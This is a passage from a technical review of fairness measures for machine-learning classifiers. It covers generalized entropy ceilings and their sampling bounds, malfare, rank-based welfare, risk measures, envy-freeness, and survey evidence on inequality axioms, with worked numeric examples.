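Comparisons between those scores need care, because the same ceiling is stricter for some than for others. A model with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives has an index at α = 2 of 0.039 if a correct decision scores 8, and 0.025 if it scores 10. A ceiling of 0.03 therefore rules out the model in the first case but allows it in the second.

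The ceiling on inequality didn't reliably reduce gaps between groups. The between-group part of the index was very small compared with the total. Loosening the ceiling narrowed the gap in false negative rates on one of the two main datasets and widened it on the other. In all four cases, the group labelled as the minority (women, or African American defendants) had the higher false negative rate and the lower false positive rate.

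This is expected, since the constraint applies only to total inequality. Even a ceiling on the between-group part would not enforce equalized odds. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are deserving, and a model refuses 20% of the deserving and accepts 10% of the undeserving in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but under the standard scores the average benefits are 0.92 and 1.01, so the between-group part is above zero. Jin and colleagues prove that equalized odds makes this part zero if the groups have the same share of deserving people.

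Their graphs include 95% confidence intervals, but these seem to reflect only the randomness of the lottery. They don't show how much the results would change with a different sample of people.

### How far to trust an index from a sample

A developer measures the index on a sample but wants the ceiling to hold for everyone the model will judge. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

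|true index − sample index| ≤ ψ √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of people in the sample and ψ depends on α and the benefit scores. If r is the score for a correct decision divided by the step between scores, then at α = 2

ψ = 4r(r + 1)/(r − 1)<sup>3</sup>.

The next table applies the bound at 95% confidence to 10,000 people, each with a benefit of 1, 2 or 3. The model makes 10% false positives and 10% false negatives. The last column gives the usual large-sample margin of error for a model chosen in advance.

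| α | Index of the model | Largest possible index | Bound on the difference | Usual margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.148 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.167 | 0.36 | 0.001 |

At α = 1 and α = 2 the bound is larger than any value the index can take, so it gives no information. Reducing it to 0.005 at α = 2 would take about 50 million people. For the standard scores of 0, 1 and 2, r is 1 and the bound is undefined, because the proof divides by the lowest possible average benefit, which is zero. Jin and colleagues conclude from the bound that small α and large r are preferable. But the usual margins of error are nearly the same for all three values of α, so sampling error is a weak reason to prefer one of them.

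The theorem is also stated too strongly. Its bound is supposed to hold for every classifier in the class at once, but it has no term for the size of the class, and the proof covers only one classifier at a time. A classifier that memorizes the labels of a million people in the training data and refuses everyone else has an index of zero on that data. If 55% of new people are deserving, its true index is 0.059, but the bound allows a difference of only 0.036. The result is valid for a model that someone fixed before seeing the data, such as one a bank buys from a vendor and tests on its own customers, but not for a model trained on the same sample.

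A later theorem in the paper does account for the size of the class, through its VC dimension, which is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions. The VC dimension is 1 for a threshold on a fixed score and 6 for a linear classifier with five features. In the α = 2 example, the later bound is about 0.30 for the threshold and 0.68 for the linear classifier, so it is still too loose to use. The step of its proof about the average benefit again treats the classifier as fixed, but a slightly larger constant would probably fix this.

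*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a different kind of bound, for gaps between two groups. The bound depends on how much information the trained model carries about its training data, rather than on the size of the model class, and it grows when one of the groups is small. The paper doesn't cover generalized entropy, but there too a flexible model can look fairer in training than it is, and an index for a small group is unreliable.

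In practice, a developer can test the model on new people, as with a welfare floor, and estimate the margin by resampling:

1. Draw n people at random from the n test cases, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the index for this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and sort the results.
4. Accept the model only if at least 95% of the results are below the ceiling.

This also works for the standard scores. For a model with 10% of each kind of mistake, the index is 0.100, with a margin of about 0.004 for 10,000 people and 0.014 for 1,000. To compare two models, the developer should apply both to the same resampled people and look at the difference, since part of the sampling error then cancels. Resampling can't reveal kinds of mistake that the test data don't contain, so it may give false confidence about a group with few members. If a model fails the test and the developer trains another, the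 second needs fresh test data.

### Equal chances or equal results

The error rate of a lottery over classifiers is straightforward to define, but it is less clear what the lottery's generalized entropy index should measure. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* uses constraints that are averages over people, so a lottery's expected error rate is the weighted average of its classifiers' rates. The index isn't such an average, because it depends on how people's benefits compare with one another.

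The table shows two lotteries under the standard scores at α = 2. Each lottery is an even-odds choice between two classifiers. In the first, all 100 people are undeserving, and one classifier accepts everyone while the other refuses everyone. In the second, all 100 people are deserving, and each classifier accepts a different half of them.

| Lottery | Average of the two indices | Index of the results with a separate draw for each person | Index of each person's average benefit |
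|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone or refuse everyone | 0 | about 0.056 | 0 |
| Accept one half or the other half | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues use the first measure, which describes an institution that draws one classifier and applies it to everybody. The ceiling then holds only on average. In the earlier example with three classifiers, the institution would draw the ordinary classifier a quarter of the time, and that classifier's index is twice the ceiling. If the institution instead draws separately for each person, the results can exceed the ceiling even when both classifiers meet it, as in the first lottery.

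Always using the first classifier would refuse the same 50 people every time. By the average of the two indices, this is exactly as unfair as the second lottery, which tosses a coin between the classifiers. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this kind of indifference in a 1967 reply to Harsanyi. He argued that if only one of two people can have a good, it is better to toss a coin than simply to give it to one of them, because the coin gives the other a fair chance. The third measure is consistent with Diamond's view, since everyone in the second lottery has an average benefit of 0.5 and the index is zero.

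The third measure is also easier to use in training. Each person's average benefit is linear in the lottery's probabilities, so the convex condition for predicted amounts applies again. However, the measure can make a model look fairer without reducing the number of people it wrongs. The earlier example had 100 people with identical features, 40 of them deserving, and accepting each with a 60% chance gave an index of 0.167. The index is only 0.083 when computed from average benefits, although the lottery still refuses about 16 deserving people.

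The better measure depends on how much the chance is worth to the people who lose. When there are fewer places than deserving applicants, a lottery at least prevents the same people from always losing. Equal chances also matter more when people face many similar decisions, as with the ten lenders in the earlier example, because independent draws spread the refusals among more people.

Neither reason applies to a defendant who awaits trial once. Nothing forces a court to detain some harmless people so that it can release others, and having had a good chance of release doesn't make up for months in jail. So in this case the index of the results seems the right one to limit. A lottery would also treat two defendants with identical records differently, and neither could learn why from the facts of the case.

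If a lender draws one classifier in January and uses it all year, the outcome is effectively fixed for an applicant in June who knows which classifier was drawn. A lender that wants to claim it gives applicants equal chances should draw separately for each applicant, record the draw so that an auditor can check it, and keep the same draw when a person reapplies. Keeping the same draw prevents people who can apply many times from getting more chances than everyone else.

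## Measures that follow from other axioms

Welfare floors and inequality ceilings both start from benefits and a particular list of axioms. A developer who works with losses instead, or who rejects one of the axioms, gets a different measure and training problem.

### Malfare: the welfare axioms applied to losses

Most learning algorithms minimize a loss, and turning losses into benefits involves arbitrary choices such as the "+1" in the standard benefit function. Cousins avoids the conversion by applying the welfare axioms directly to losses, and calls the resulting measure of total harm malfare. Monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and independence of unconcerned people carry over, except that a higher number now means a worse result. The other axioms change:

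- **Reversed transfer principle:** making losses more equal without changing their average must not increase malfare.
- **Multiplicative linearity:** multiplying every loss by λ multiplies malfare by λ. This implies independence of common scale, and it gives malfare the same unit as the loss.
- **Unit scale:** if everyone has a loss of 1, malfare is 1.

Only the power means with an exponent p of at least 1 satisfy all of these:

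M<sub>p</sub>(s) = [Σ w<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>]<sup>1/p</sup>.

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the average loss of group i and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight, usually its share of the population. The Debreu–Gorman result for welfare limits the ranking to sums of powers or logarithms. Linearity and unit scale require malfare to equal c when everyone's loss is c, which explains the pth root. The reversed transfer principle rules out exponents below 1, because s<sup>p</sup> would then flatten as s grows, so an extra loss would count less for a group that was already worse off.

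The table compares two models on two groups of equal size, using error rates as losses.

| Model | Error rates | Malfare, p = 1 | Malfare, p = 2 | Malfare, p → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10% and 30% | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.300 |
| K | 22% and 22% | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

At p = 1 malfare is the average loss, so J is better. At p = 2 K is slightly better, and as p grows malfare approaches the loss of the worst-off group.

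To train a model, the developer minimizes the malfare of the groups' average losses. This problem is convex for any convex loss, whereas the argument for the welfare floor depended on benefits being linear in the prediction. Malfare also removes the incentive to accept everyone, because a model without mistakes has a malfare of zero. However, an undeserved loan now counts as harm to the person who receives it.

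Cousins tested this on the Adult census data, using five racial groups, with white people making up 85% of the data. At p = 1, the model did poorly for small and marginalized groups. As p rose, training losses generally grew for white and Asian people and shrank for the others. The Black group, about 10% of the data, improved first, while the Native American group, about 1%, improved sharply only at larger p. The model also overfitted more as p rose, because a high p gives great influence to groups with only a few hundred members.

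### Why maximizing negative loss is different

Welfare functions in the power family need utilities of zero or more, so malfare cannot be defined as welfare with utility set to minus the loss. Subtracting the loss from a constant can make the utilities nonnegative, but the ranking then depends on the constant. As the constant grows, every welfare function in the family approaches the plain average, and any priority for the worse off disappears. For losses without an upper limit, such as squared error, no constant guarantees nonnegative utilities.

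Even when the constant is natural, as with accuracy (1 minus the error rate), welfare and malfare imply different trade-offs. Welfare at α = −3, applied to accuracy, ranks K above J, as malfare does at p = 2. Now suppose that every error rate falls to a tenth of its value, so that J has 1% and 3% and K has 2.2% for both groups. Malfare still ranks K higher, because all the losses shrank by the same factor. Welfare now ranks J higher, because the ratio of 99% to 97% accuracy is close to 1. Someone who thinks that a group with three times the errors of another is badly treated, even when errors are rare, should therefore use malfare.

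A more elaborate conversion, which defines utility as 1 divided by the squared loss, does work: welfare at α = −1 then gives the same ranking as malfare at p = 2. Cousins sets such conversions aside because they bias estimates. Applying a nonlinear function to each loss in a sample and averaging the results does not give an unbiased estimate of that function of the true average loss.

### How much data malfare needs

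Suppose a developer measures a fixed model's losses on m people from each of g groups, and no loss exceeds r. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|true malfare − sample malfare| ≤ r √(ln(2g/δ)/(2m)).

The bound is the same for every p ≥ 1, because these power means never change by more than the largest change in any group's loss. With 1,000 people per group, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.043 for one group and 0.051 for five.

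Welfare has no such guarantee. Suppose everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while in another group one person in a million has 1 and the rest have 0. If the second group has a weight of 1%, welfare at α = 0 is 0.000001<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 0.87. A sample of 1,000 people from that group will almost certainly contain only zeros, so the estimate will be 0. Cousins shows that examples like this can require arbitrarily large samples.

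These results lead to fair-PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class of models is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. The sample size it needs may depend on ε, δ and the complexity of the class, but not on the population. Fair-PAC learning requires the same guarantee for malfare, with one algorithm that works for any number of groups, any weights and any p ≥ 1. The sample size may then also depend on the number of groups.

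If some model in the class has zero loss for every group, an ordinary learner is enough. The developer trains it on an equal mixture of the g groups. Once the average loss is at most ε/g, no group's loss can exceed ε. The problem is harder when groups conflict, as when one always wants answer a and the other always wants b. An ordinary learner then gives everyone the answer that the more heavily weighted group wants. With equal weights, every mix of the two answers has the same average loss, so no choice of weights reliably leads the learner to the even split that minimizes the larger loss.

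Minimizing malfare on the sample still works if, with enough data, sample losses are close to true losses for all models in the class at once. For binary classification, Cousins proves that fair-PAC learning is possible exactly when ordinary PAC learning is. For convex losses, under standard conditions, a gradient method also finds the model efficiently. Cousins's 2021 paper leaves open whether the two kinds of learning are equivalent for every loss.

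### From an inequality ceiling to a single objective

Minimizing malfare is closely related to imposing an inequality ceiling. At p = 2,

malfare = average loss × √(1 + 2I<sub>2</sub>),

where I<sub>2</sub> is the generalized entropy of the losses. For model J this is 0.2 × √1.25, or 0.224. Now take the model with the lowest malfare and set a ceiling at its own I<sub>2</sub>. Any other model under that ceiling with a lower average loss would also have lower malfare, which is impossible. So the model with the lowest malfare also solves a ceiling problem, and the objective has in effect chosen the ceiling. Cousins makes the corresponding point about welfare and the Atkinson index. The converse fails, since a ceiling that a regulator picks in advance may select a model that doesn't minimize malfare at that p.

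A single objective also needs less data than a ceiling on inequality. Cousins imagines three models with average benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The first has no inequality, the second is just below the ceiling and the third is just above it. To choose correctly between the second and third, a developer has to estimate inequality more precisely than their distance from the ceiling, which can be arbitrarily small. Under a single objective, two models that are hard to tell apart are nearly equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. A ceiling is still better when an outside party, such as a court, has to check compliance with a fixed limit.

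### When each person is a group

Cousins states the theory for groups and averages the losses within each group first, so malfare ignores unfairness within a group. Treating each person as a group fixes this, but malfare then adds little for yes-or-no decisions. With the 0-1 loss, malfare is the error rate raised to the power 1/p, so for every finite p it ranks models exactly by accuracy. If a wrongful refusal has a loss of 2 and an undeserved favour a loss of 1, p only sets how many favours count as much as one refusal, which is 2<sup>p</sup>. For predicted amounts, malfare of the absolute errors at p = 2 is the root mean squared error, which ordinary regression already minimizes.

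The sample bound also becomes useless when 1,000 people are treated as 1,000 groups of one, because it is 2.3 and no loss exceeds 1. A developer can instead treat the people as a sample from one population and estimate the average of loss<sup>p</sup>. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 0.043 at p = 1, but it rises to 0.21 at p = 2 and 0.73 at p = 10. Malfare is therefore most useful with a few sizeable groups and a loss that measures real harm, such as the errors of a medical test.

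### Rank-based welfare

The welfare axioms require that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. Someone who thinks a person's position relative to others matters has to give this axiom up. The economist John Weymark's generalized Gini welfare, from 1981, does so. It sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing positive weights:

W(b) = w<sub>1</sub>b<sub>(1)</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>b<sub>(2)</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>b<sub>(n)</sub>, where w<sub>1</sub> > w<sub>2</sub> > … > w<sub>n</sub> > 0.

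Here b<sub>(1)</sub> is the lowest benefit. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a developer must either give Ann and Ben a benefit of 3 each or give Ann 1 and Ben 8. The choice doesn't affect Cal.

| Cal's benefit | Welfare if Ann and Ben get 3 and 3 | Welfare if they get 1 and 8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 and 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 3 and 3 |

Ann's loss counts double when Cal has nothing, because she is never the worst off. If Cal has 3 instead, Ann becomes the worst off and her loss counts triple, which reverses the choice.

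Giving up independence has the advantage that the ranking of models doesn't depend on where the benefit scale has its zero or how large its unit is. Adding the same amount to all benefits raises W equally for every model, and multiplying all benefits by the same positive number multiplies W by that number. Rank-based welfare therefore suits an analyst who can defend equal steps between a wrongful refusal, a correct decision and an undeserved favour, but can't defend the claim that a refusal leaves a person with nothing.

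The analyst must choose the weights. Weights that fall in equal steps from (2n − 1)/n<sup>2</sup> to 1/n<sup>2</sup> make W equal to the average benefit times one minus the Gini index. These weights strongly protect people who are wrongly refused. In a large population, a model that wrongly refuses 10% of people would have to wrongly accept another 44% to match a perfect model's W. However, accepting everyone still maximizes W, and this family of measures, like the Gini index, can't be split into between-group and within-group parts.

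W gives larger weights to smaller benefits, so it equals the lowest total that any assignment of the weights to people could give. As a minimum of linear functions, it is concave in the benefits. This is convenient for training, because a floor on W is then a convex constraint whenever benefits are linear in the prediction.

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) also starts from convexity, but measures only how unequal outcomes are. It replaces scale invariance with translation invariance and requires that doubling all outcomes doubles the measure. For two people, the only measures that satisfy all its axioms are constant multiples of the gap between their outcomes.

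In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) apply generalized Gini welfare to sequences of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. The researchers assume that this reward is the sum of separate rewards for different users or objectives. They leave a trained policy unchanged and train a second network on records of its behaviour. This network estimates how each possible action would affect welfare, and the program multiplies the policy's action probabilities by a score based on the estimate. The network needs data on what each user has received so far, because a user's rank depends on these running totals.

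Siddique and colleagues report that their method substantially raises welfare in several test domains while preserving performance on the original task. It lets an operator change the fairness goal without retraining the policy, but only if the separate rewards are visible during use. The method applies W to the users' expected totals, so it can count a coin toss as perfectly fair, as an inequality index of average benefits can.

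### Measures borrowed from financial risk

A bank that holds risky investments worries more about its worst possible losses than about its average loss. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, treat losses across groups of people as financial analysts treat losses across possible futures. They call R a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
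| Convexity | Blending two patterns of losses gives a risk no higher than the same blend of their risks |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying all losses by λ > 0 multiplies R by λ |
| Monotonicity | R does not fall when losses rise |
| Lower semicontinuity | If a series of patterns all have a risk of at most C, so does the pattern they approach |
| Translation | Adding C to every loss adds C to R |
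| Aversity | R is higher than the average loss unless all losses are equal |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of losses matters, not who bears them |

These measures differ from malfare mainly because they satisfy the translation axiom, which requires that adding the same amount to every loss raise the measure by that amount. Malfare at p = 2 violates this axiom. It is 1.41 for losses of 0 and 2, and adding 1 to both losses raises it to 2.24 instead of 2.41. The new set of axioms also omits independence of unconcerned people.

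Williamson and Menon defend convexity because, without it, dividing people into finer groups could lower the measured risk. Convexity also keeps training easy. The average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation satisfies this axiom, since the standard deviation is convex, although Williamson and Menon say it does not. It can fail monotonicity, however. With two groups of equal size, losses of 0 and 1, and a multiplier of 2, the score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the first group's loss rises to 1, the score falls to 1, so levelling down improves the score.

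Their main example avoids this. Conditional value at risk is the average loss of the worst-off share of people or groups. If that share is q, then

R<sub>q</sub> = min over ρ of { ρ + (1/q) × average of max(loss − ρ, 0) }.

For five people with losses of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the worst-off 40% have an average loss of 0.8. The formula gives the same result: at ρ = 0.6, only the last person's loss exceeds the threshold, by 0.4, and 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.4/5 = 0.8. (Williamson and Menon's parameter is 1 − q, although two of their formulas treat it as q.) When q is 1, the measure is the average loss, and as q approaches 0, it becomes the largest loss. Williamson and Menon associate these extremes with Harsanyi and Rawls, and cite an experiment by Traub and colleagues in which a rule between the two best fitted people's attitudes.

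The formula turns directly into a training problem. The developer minimizes

ρ + [1/(qn)] Σ max(loss<sub>i</sub> − ρ, 0)

over the model's weights and ρ together, where loss<sub>i</sub> is the average loss of group i and n is the number of groups. If the loss is convex, so is the whole problem. For a given ρ, the model gets no credit for improving a group whose loss is already below the threshold.

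Williamson and Menon tested this on synthetic data and on the Adult data with two gender groups. As q fell, the difference between the groups' losses shrank and the average loss rose. They measured both with the smooth training loss, so the results don't show how the actual decisions changed.

This approach extends easily from groups to individuals. With one person per group, the developer minimizes the average of the largest individual losses, which other researchers had already proposed to make classifiers robust. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, likewise notes that a risk measure can limit the highest losses across all individuals. The loss has to be graded, though, because with the 0-1 loss, R<sub>q</sub> is the error rate divided by q, capped at 1, and is therefore the same for all models with error rates of q or higher. The highest losses may also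 belong to people whose labels are wrong, and a model trained to reduce those losses will learn the errors in the labels.

*Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) applies risk measures inside each class of a problem with several labels, so that a few very large losses still count when the class average is good. One suitable measure is the average loss plus a multiple of the average excess, which is the average amount by which losses exceed the average loss. For the five people above, the average loss is 0.38 and the average excess is 0.168, so a multiplier of 1 gives 0.548. A follow-up, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), extends the approach to groups as well as classes.

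A risk measure works well for protecting a fixed share of people, such as the worst-served tenth, but is less suitable when everyone's outcome should influence the choice between models. Williamson and Menon also show how to derive an inequality measure from a risk measure and vice versa. Many but not all of the desirable properties carry over.

### Letting people judge by their own preferences

The measures so far put everyone's outcome on one scale. For targeted advertising that is awkward, because one person wants to see job offers and another wants shoes. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, borrow two conditions from the economics of dividing goods. Let u<sub>i</sub>(o) be person i's utility from outcome o, and o<sub>i</sub> the outcome that person i receives. For every pair of people i and j,

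- **envy-freeness** requires u<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>j</sub>)
- **equitability** requires u<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>) = u<sub>j</sub>(o<sub>j</sub>).

Envy-freeness compares outcomes by one person's preferences at a time, so it needs neither a common scale of benefit nor a measure of how similar two people are. Equitability needs a common scale because it compares how much different people benefit. If one person values only advertisement A and another values only B, showing B to both is envy-free but not equitable.

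Both conditions are too strict for loans or bail. Everyone wants the same outcome, so envy-freeness requires the same decision, or the same chance, for all. Hossain and colleagues therefore relax them to groups. Group G's envy of group H is the average, over all pairs of a member x of G and a member y of H, of

u<sub>x</sub>(o<sub>y</sub>) − u<sub>x</sub>(o<sub>x</sub>),

and it must not exceed a tolerance ε. Group equitability limits the difference between the groups' average utilities in the same way. With suitable utilities and groups, both conditions can reproduce statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, much as different benefit scores do.

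These relaxations lose some of the appeal of the original ideas. Averaging utilities over a group again requires comparing different people's utilities, so group envy-freeness also needs a common scale. Hossain and colleagues scale each person's utilities to sum to 1 over all outcomes, and argue that money or the chance of a preferred outcome often provides a shared unit. If utility is the benefit, group equitability requires only that the between-group part of an inequality index be zero, so it does not limit inequality within groups.

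Envy-freeness and equal average utility can also conflict. Suppose members of group G value job advertisements at 0.9 and shoe advertisements at 0.1, while members of H value them at 0.6 and 0.4. Showing everyone job advertisements causes no envy, but the average utilities are 0.9 for G and 0.6 for H. Members of H already see the advertisements they value most, so equalizing the averages requires making G worse off, for example by showing its members shoe advertisements 37.5% of the time. Members of G then envy members of H by 0.3. In a case like this, envy-freeness seems the better condition.

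Earlier researchers asked whether a group would prefer the classifier that a company uses for another group. Hossain and colleagues point out that a company could pass this test with a classifier for the favoured group that recognizes members of the other group and refuses them, so they would gain nothing by switching. Comparing the outcomes that people actually receive closes this loophole.

They train a mixture of linear classifiers, replacing losses and utilities with convex upper bounds and adding a penalty for violations. They tested this on simulated advertising data with five advertisements and, by default, four groups. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the penalty cut group envy by roughly half or more, and a separate penalty cut equitability violations by about 30% or more. A method for individual envy-freeness produced slightly less envy at a slightly higher loss, but it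 took so much longer that they left it out of the larger tests. The simulations show that the training works, but they don't measure how much real users would gain, because the utilities were random.

The sample size sufficient for the guarantee to hold for new people grows only with the logarithm of the number of group pairs, but the constants are huge. For five advertisements, 14 features and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about six billion pairs of people, whereas one set of simulations used 100 people for training. A developer should therefore check envy on fresh data.

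The alternatives compare as follows.

| Change to the axioms | Measure | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Apply them to losses, reverse the transfer principle, add linearity and unit scale | Malfare: a power mean of losses with p ≥ 1 | Minimize the power mean of the groups' average losses |
| Drop independence of unconcerned people | Generalized Gini welfare: a weighted sum of sorted benefits | Set a floor on it or maximize it; in reinforcement learning, reweight a trained policy's actions |
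| Drop independence, add the translation axiom for losses | Fairness risk measures, such as the average loss of the worst-off share | Minimize over the model and a loss threshold together |
| Let each person value others' outcomes by their own preferences | Envy between people or groups | Penalize a convex bound on average group envy |
| Require equal utilities instead of ranking unequal ones | Gap in utility between people or groups | Penalize a convex bound on the gap in group averages |

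## Testing whether the measure captures unfairness

The axioms determine which formulas can be used, and the training methods show how to apply those formulas. Neither establishes that a model with a lower index treats people more fairly. That depends on whether the measures leave out something fairness requires, whether they count bad luck as injustice, whether people accept the axioms, and whether the resulting limits help anyone.

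### Similar treatment or equal benefits

Speicher and colleagues object that releasing every defendant satisfies the similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues, and that reversing all of a model's decisions doesn't change whether it meets the condition. They conclude that the condition gives no meaningful measure of fairness "when considered independent of prediction accuracy". But Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the condition to be used alone, since their method also minimizes a loss. If the loss counts mistakes, reversing a model that is right about 80% of people raises its error rate from 20% to 80%, so the method would not select the reversed model.

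This reply works only if the loss counts mistakes. If the loss measures profit, a lender that earns most of its money from late fees might prefer the reversed model, and the similarity condition would not rule that model out.

The benefit index has a similar weakness, because it can be low even for a model that is wrong about everyone. At α = 2, such a model has a suitably high index of 0.611 if 55% of people are deserving, but only 0.026 if 5% are. That is almost the same as the index of 0.025 for a model that is right about 95% of people and makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Both approaches therefore need a separate measure of accuracy.

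The similarity condition and the index also capture different complaints. A wrongly refused applicant may object that a nearly identical person got the loan. An anonymous index does not capture that comparison. Suppose instead that a bank refuses a recent immigrant who would have repaid but has no credit history. The similarity condition may permit this because the immigrant's record differs from everyone else's, but the index counts it as a wrongful refusal.

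The similarity condition also has the practical advantage that an auditor can check it on the day of the decision. Calculating a benefit requires the true label, and a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) mentions a lender that knows the characteristics of many applicants but the repayment outcomes of relatively few. A lender is therefore least likely to have records of its wrongful refusals, the mistakes that produce the lowest benefits.

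The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), argues that treating similar people similarly can't serve as a definition of fairness. People can be treated similarly and still unfairly, a similarity measure learned from human judgements may reproduce their biases, and choosing the measure requires prior moral judgements. For many tasks, the relevant values may also be too different to combine into one distance. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is one tool among several. The need for prior moral judgements and the difficulty of combining different values also affect benefit scores, because someone has to put months in jail and an undeserved release on the same scale.

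In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), Reuben Binns argues that individual and group fairness conflict mainly when people apply the measures bluntly, since the same egalitarian principles can motivate both. Binns also distinguishes treating similar people similarly from the legal idea of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to judge each case on its own facts. A model that generalizes from other people's records doesn't meet this requirement, even if it gives everyone equal benefits.

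### Injustice or bad luck

Two equally careful decisions can turn out differently because nobody knows the outcome in advance. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants. According to the best available records, 50 have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 40% chance. The lender approves the first 50 and refuses the rest. Five of the approved applicants default, and 20 of the refused ones would have repaid. Under the standard scores, the index at α = 2 is 0.157, although the lender used all the information it had and treated applicants with the same chance of repaying alike.

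A measure based on expected outcomes replaces the true label with π, the chance that the person is deserving. The expected benefit is then ŷ − π + 1, which is 1.1 for each approved applicant and 0.6 for each refused one. Because the index is decomposable, it can be split exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. If people with the same chance form a group, the between-group part is the inequality in expected benefits, here 0.043. The within-group part, 0.114, is due to luck and makes up 73% of the measured unfairness.

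The next table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Errors | Index of results | Index of expected benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only those with a 90% chance | 25% | 0.157 | 0.043 |
| Approve everyone | 35% | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Approve each person with a probability equal to their chance of repaying | 33% | about 0.165 | 0 |

The lottery in the last row gives everyone an expected benefit of 1, so it is perfectly fair under a measure based on expected outcomes. But it produces more mistakes than the first policy and slightly more unequal actual results. Some people may still like the idea. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) cites a study of loan decisions in which people preferred a similar rule, where a person's probability of approval is proportional to the chance that they are the best choice.

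Whether to count luck depends on what the measure is for. The lender in the example was not careless, so the index of expected benefits seems a better basis for blame. But the 20 people it wrongly refused still go without a loan they would have repaid. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a survey of research on distributive justice, reports that people consistently distinguish effort, for which individuals are responsible, from luck, for which they should be compensated. A wrongful refusal based on how similar people behaved is bad luck in this sense. Such a refusal can justify a right of appeal even when nobody is to blame, and the index of results better shows how many people need one.

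Measuring expected benefits can also make a lender look fairer because it knows less. If the lender kept no records, it would estimate a 65% chance for everyone and approve them all. Its index of expected benefits would be zero instead of 0.017, although its decisions would be the same as in the second row. Records can also be less informative for some groups than for others. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. More of the mistakes about those groups then look like luck, even if better data would have prevented them. An auditor should therefore estimate the chances from the best information the lender could reasonably have obtained.

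### Do people accept the axioms?

In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1992) surveyed 1,108 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany, using a questionnaire with both numerical examples and verbal statements of the axioms. In *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, Jancewicz repeated the study with about 130 Polish students and interviewed some of them. The table shows the share of students whose answers agreed with each axiom.

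| Axiom | Original, numerical | Original, verbal | Polish, numerical | Polish, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | 35% | 60% | 38% | 55% |
| Decomposability | 57% | 40% | about 50% | 27% |
| Population invariance | 58% | 66% | 51% | 60% |
| Scale invariance | 37% | 47% | 16% | 45% |
| Translation invariance | 17% | 35% | 26% | 60% |

For the transfer principle, the students compared the incomes (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). Transferring 1 from the middle person to the second poorest turns the first list into the second and lowers generalized entropy at α = 2 from 0.184 to 0.176. Yet 42% of the original sample thought the second list was more unequal. In the Polish interviews, people who disagreed with the axiom often said that the first list had regular gaps and that the second left the poorest person further behind the others. Most interviewees hadn't noticed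 the transfer. When Jancewicz pointed out that their answers conflicted, they reluctantly changed one. The share who agree with an axiom may therefore depend heavily on how the question presents it.

Questions about welfare produced similar disagreement. Schokkaert and Tarroux summarize answers from 620 students in five cities. In the numerical questions, 47% accepted the transfer principle and 54% accepted monotonicity. In the verbal questions, the shares were 33% and 55%. Students rejected monotonicity mainly when the gain went to someone with a high income. They also seemed to consider the incomes of people not involved in a transfer when judging it, which conflicts with the independence axiom behind the power family of welfare functions.

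Amiel and Cowell (1996) argue in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* that the usual version of the transfer principle may not match how people perceive inequality. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) attributes the problem to the assumption that a smaller gap between two people means less inequality overall.

This evidence is less damaging for yes-or-no decisions than for incomes. The standard scores allow only three levels of benefit (0, 1 and 2), so the only equalizing transfer between two people moves one unit from someone at the top to someone at the bottom. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people almost always accept a transfer from the highest income to the lowest. People disagree about transfers in the middle of the distribution, which can arise when a model predicts salaries or other amounts. Still, the students judged incomes, and they might think differently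 about loans or bail.

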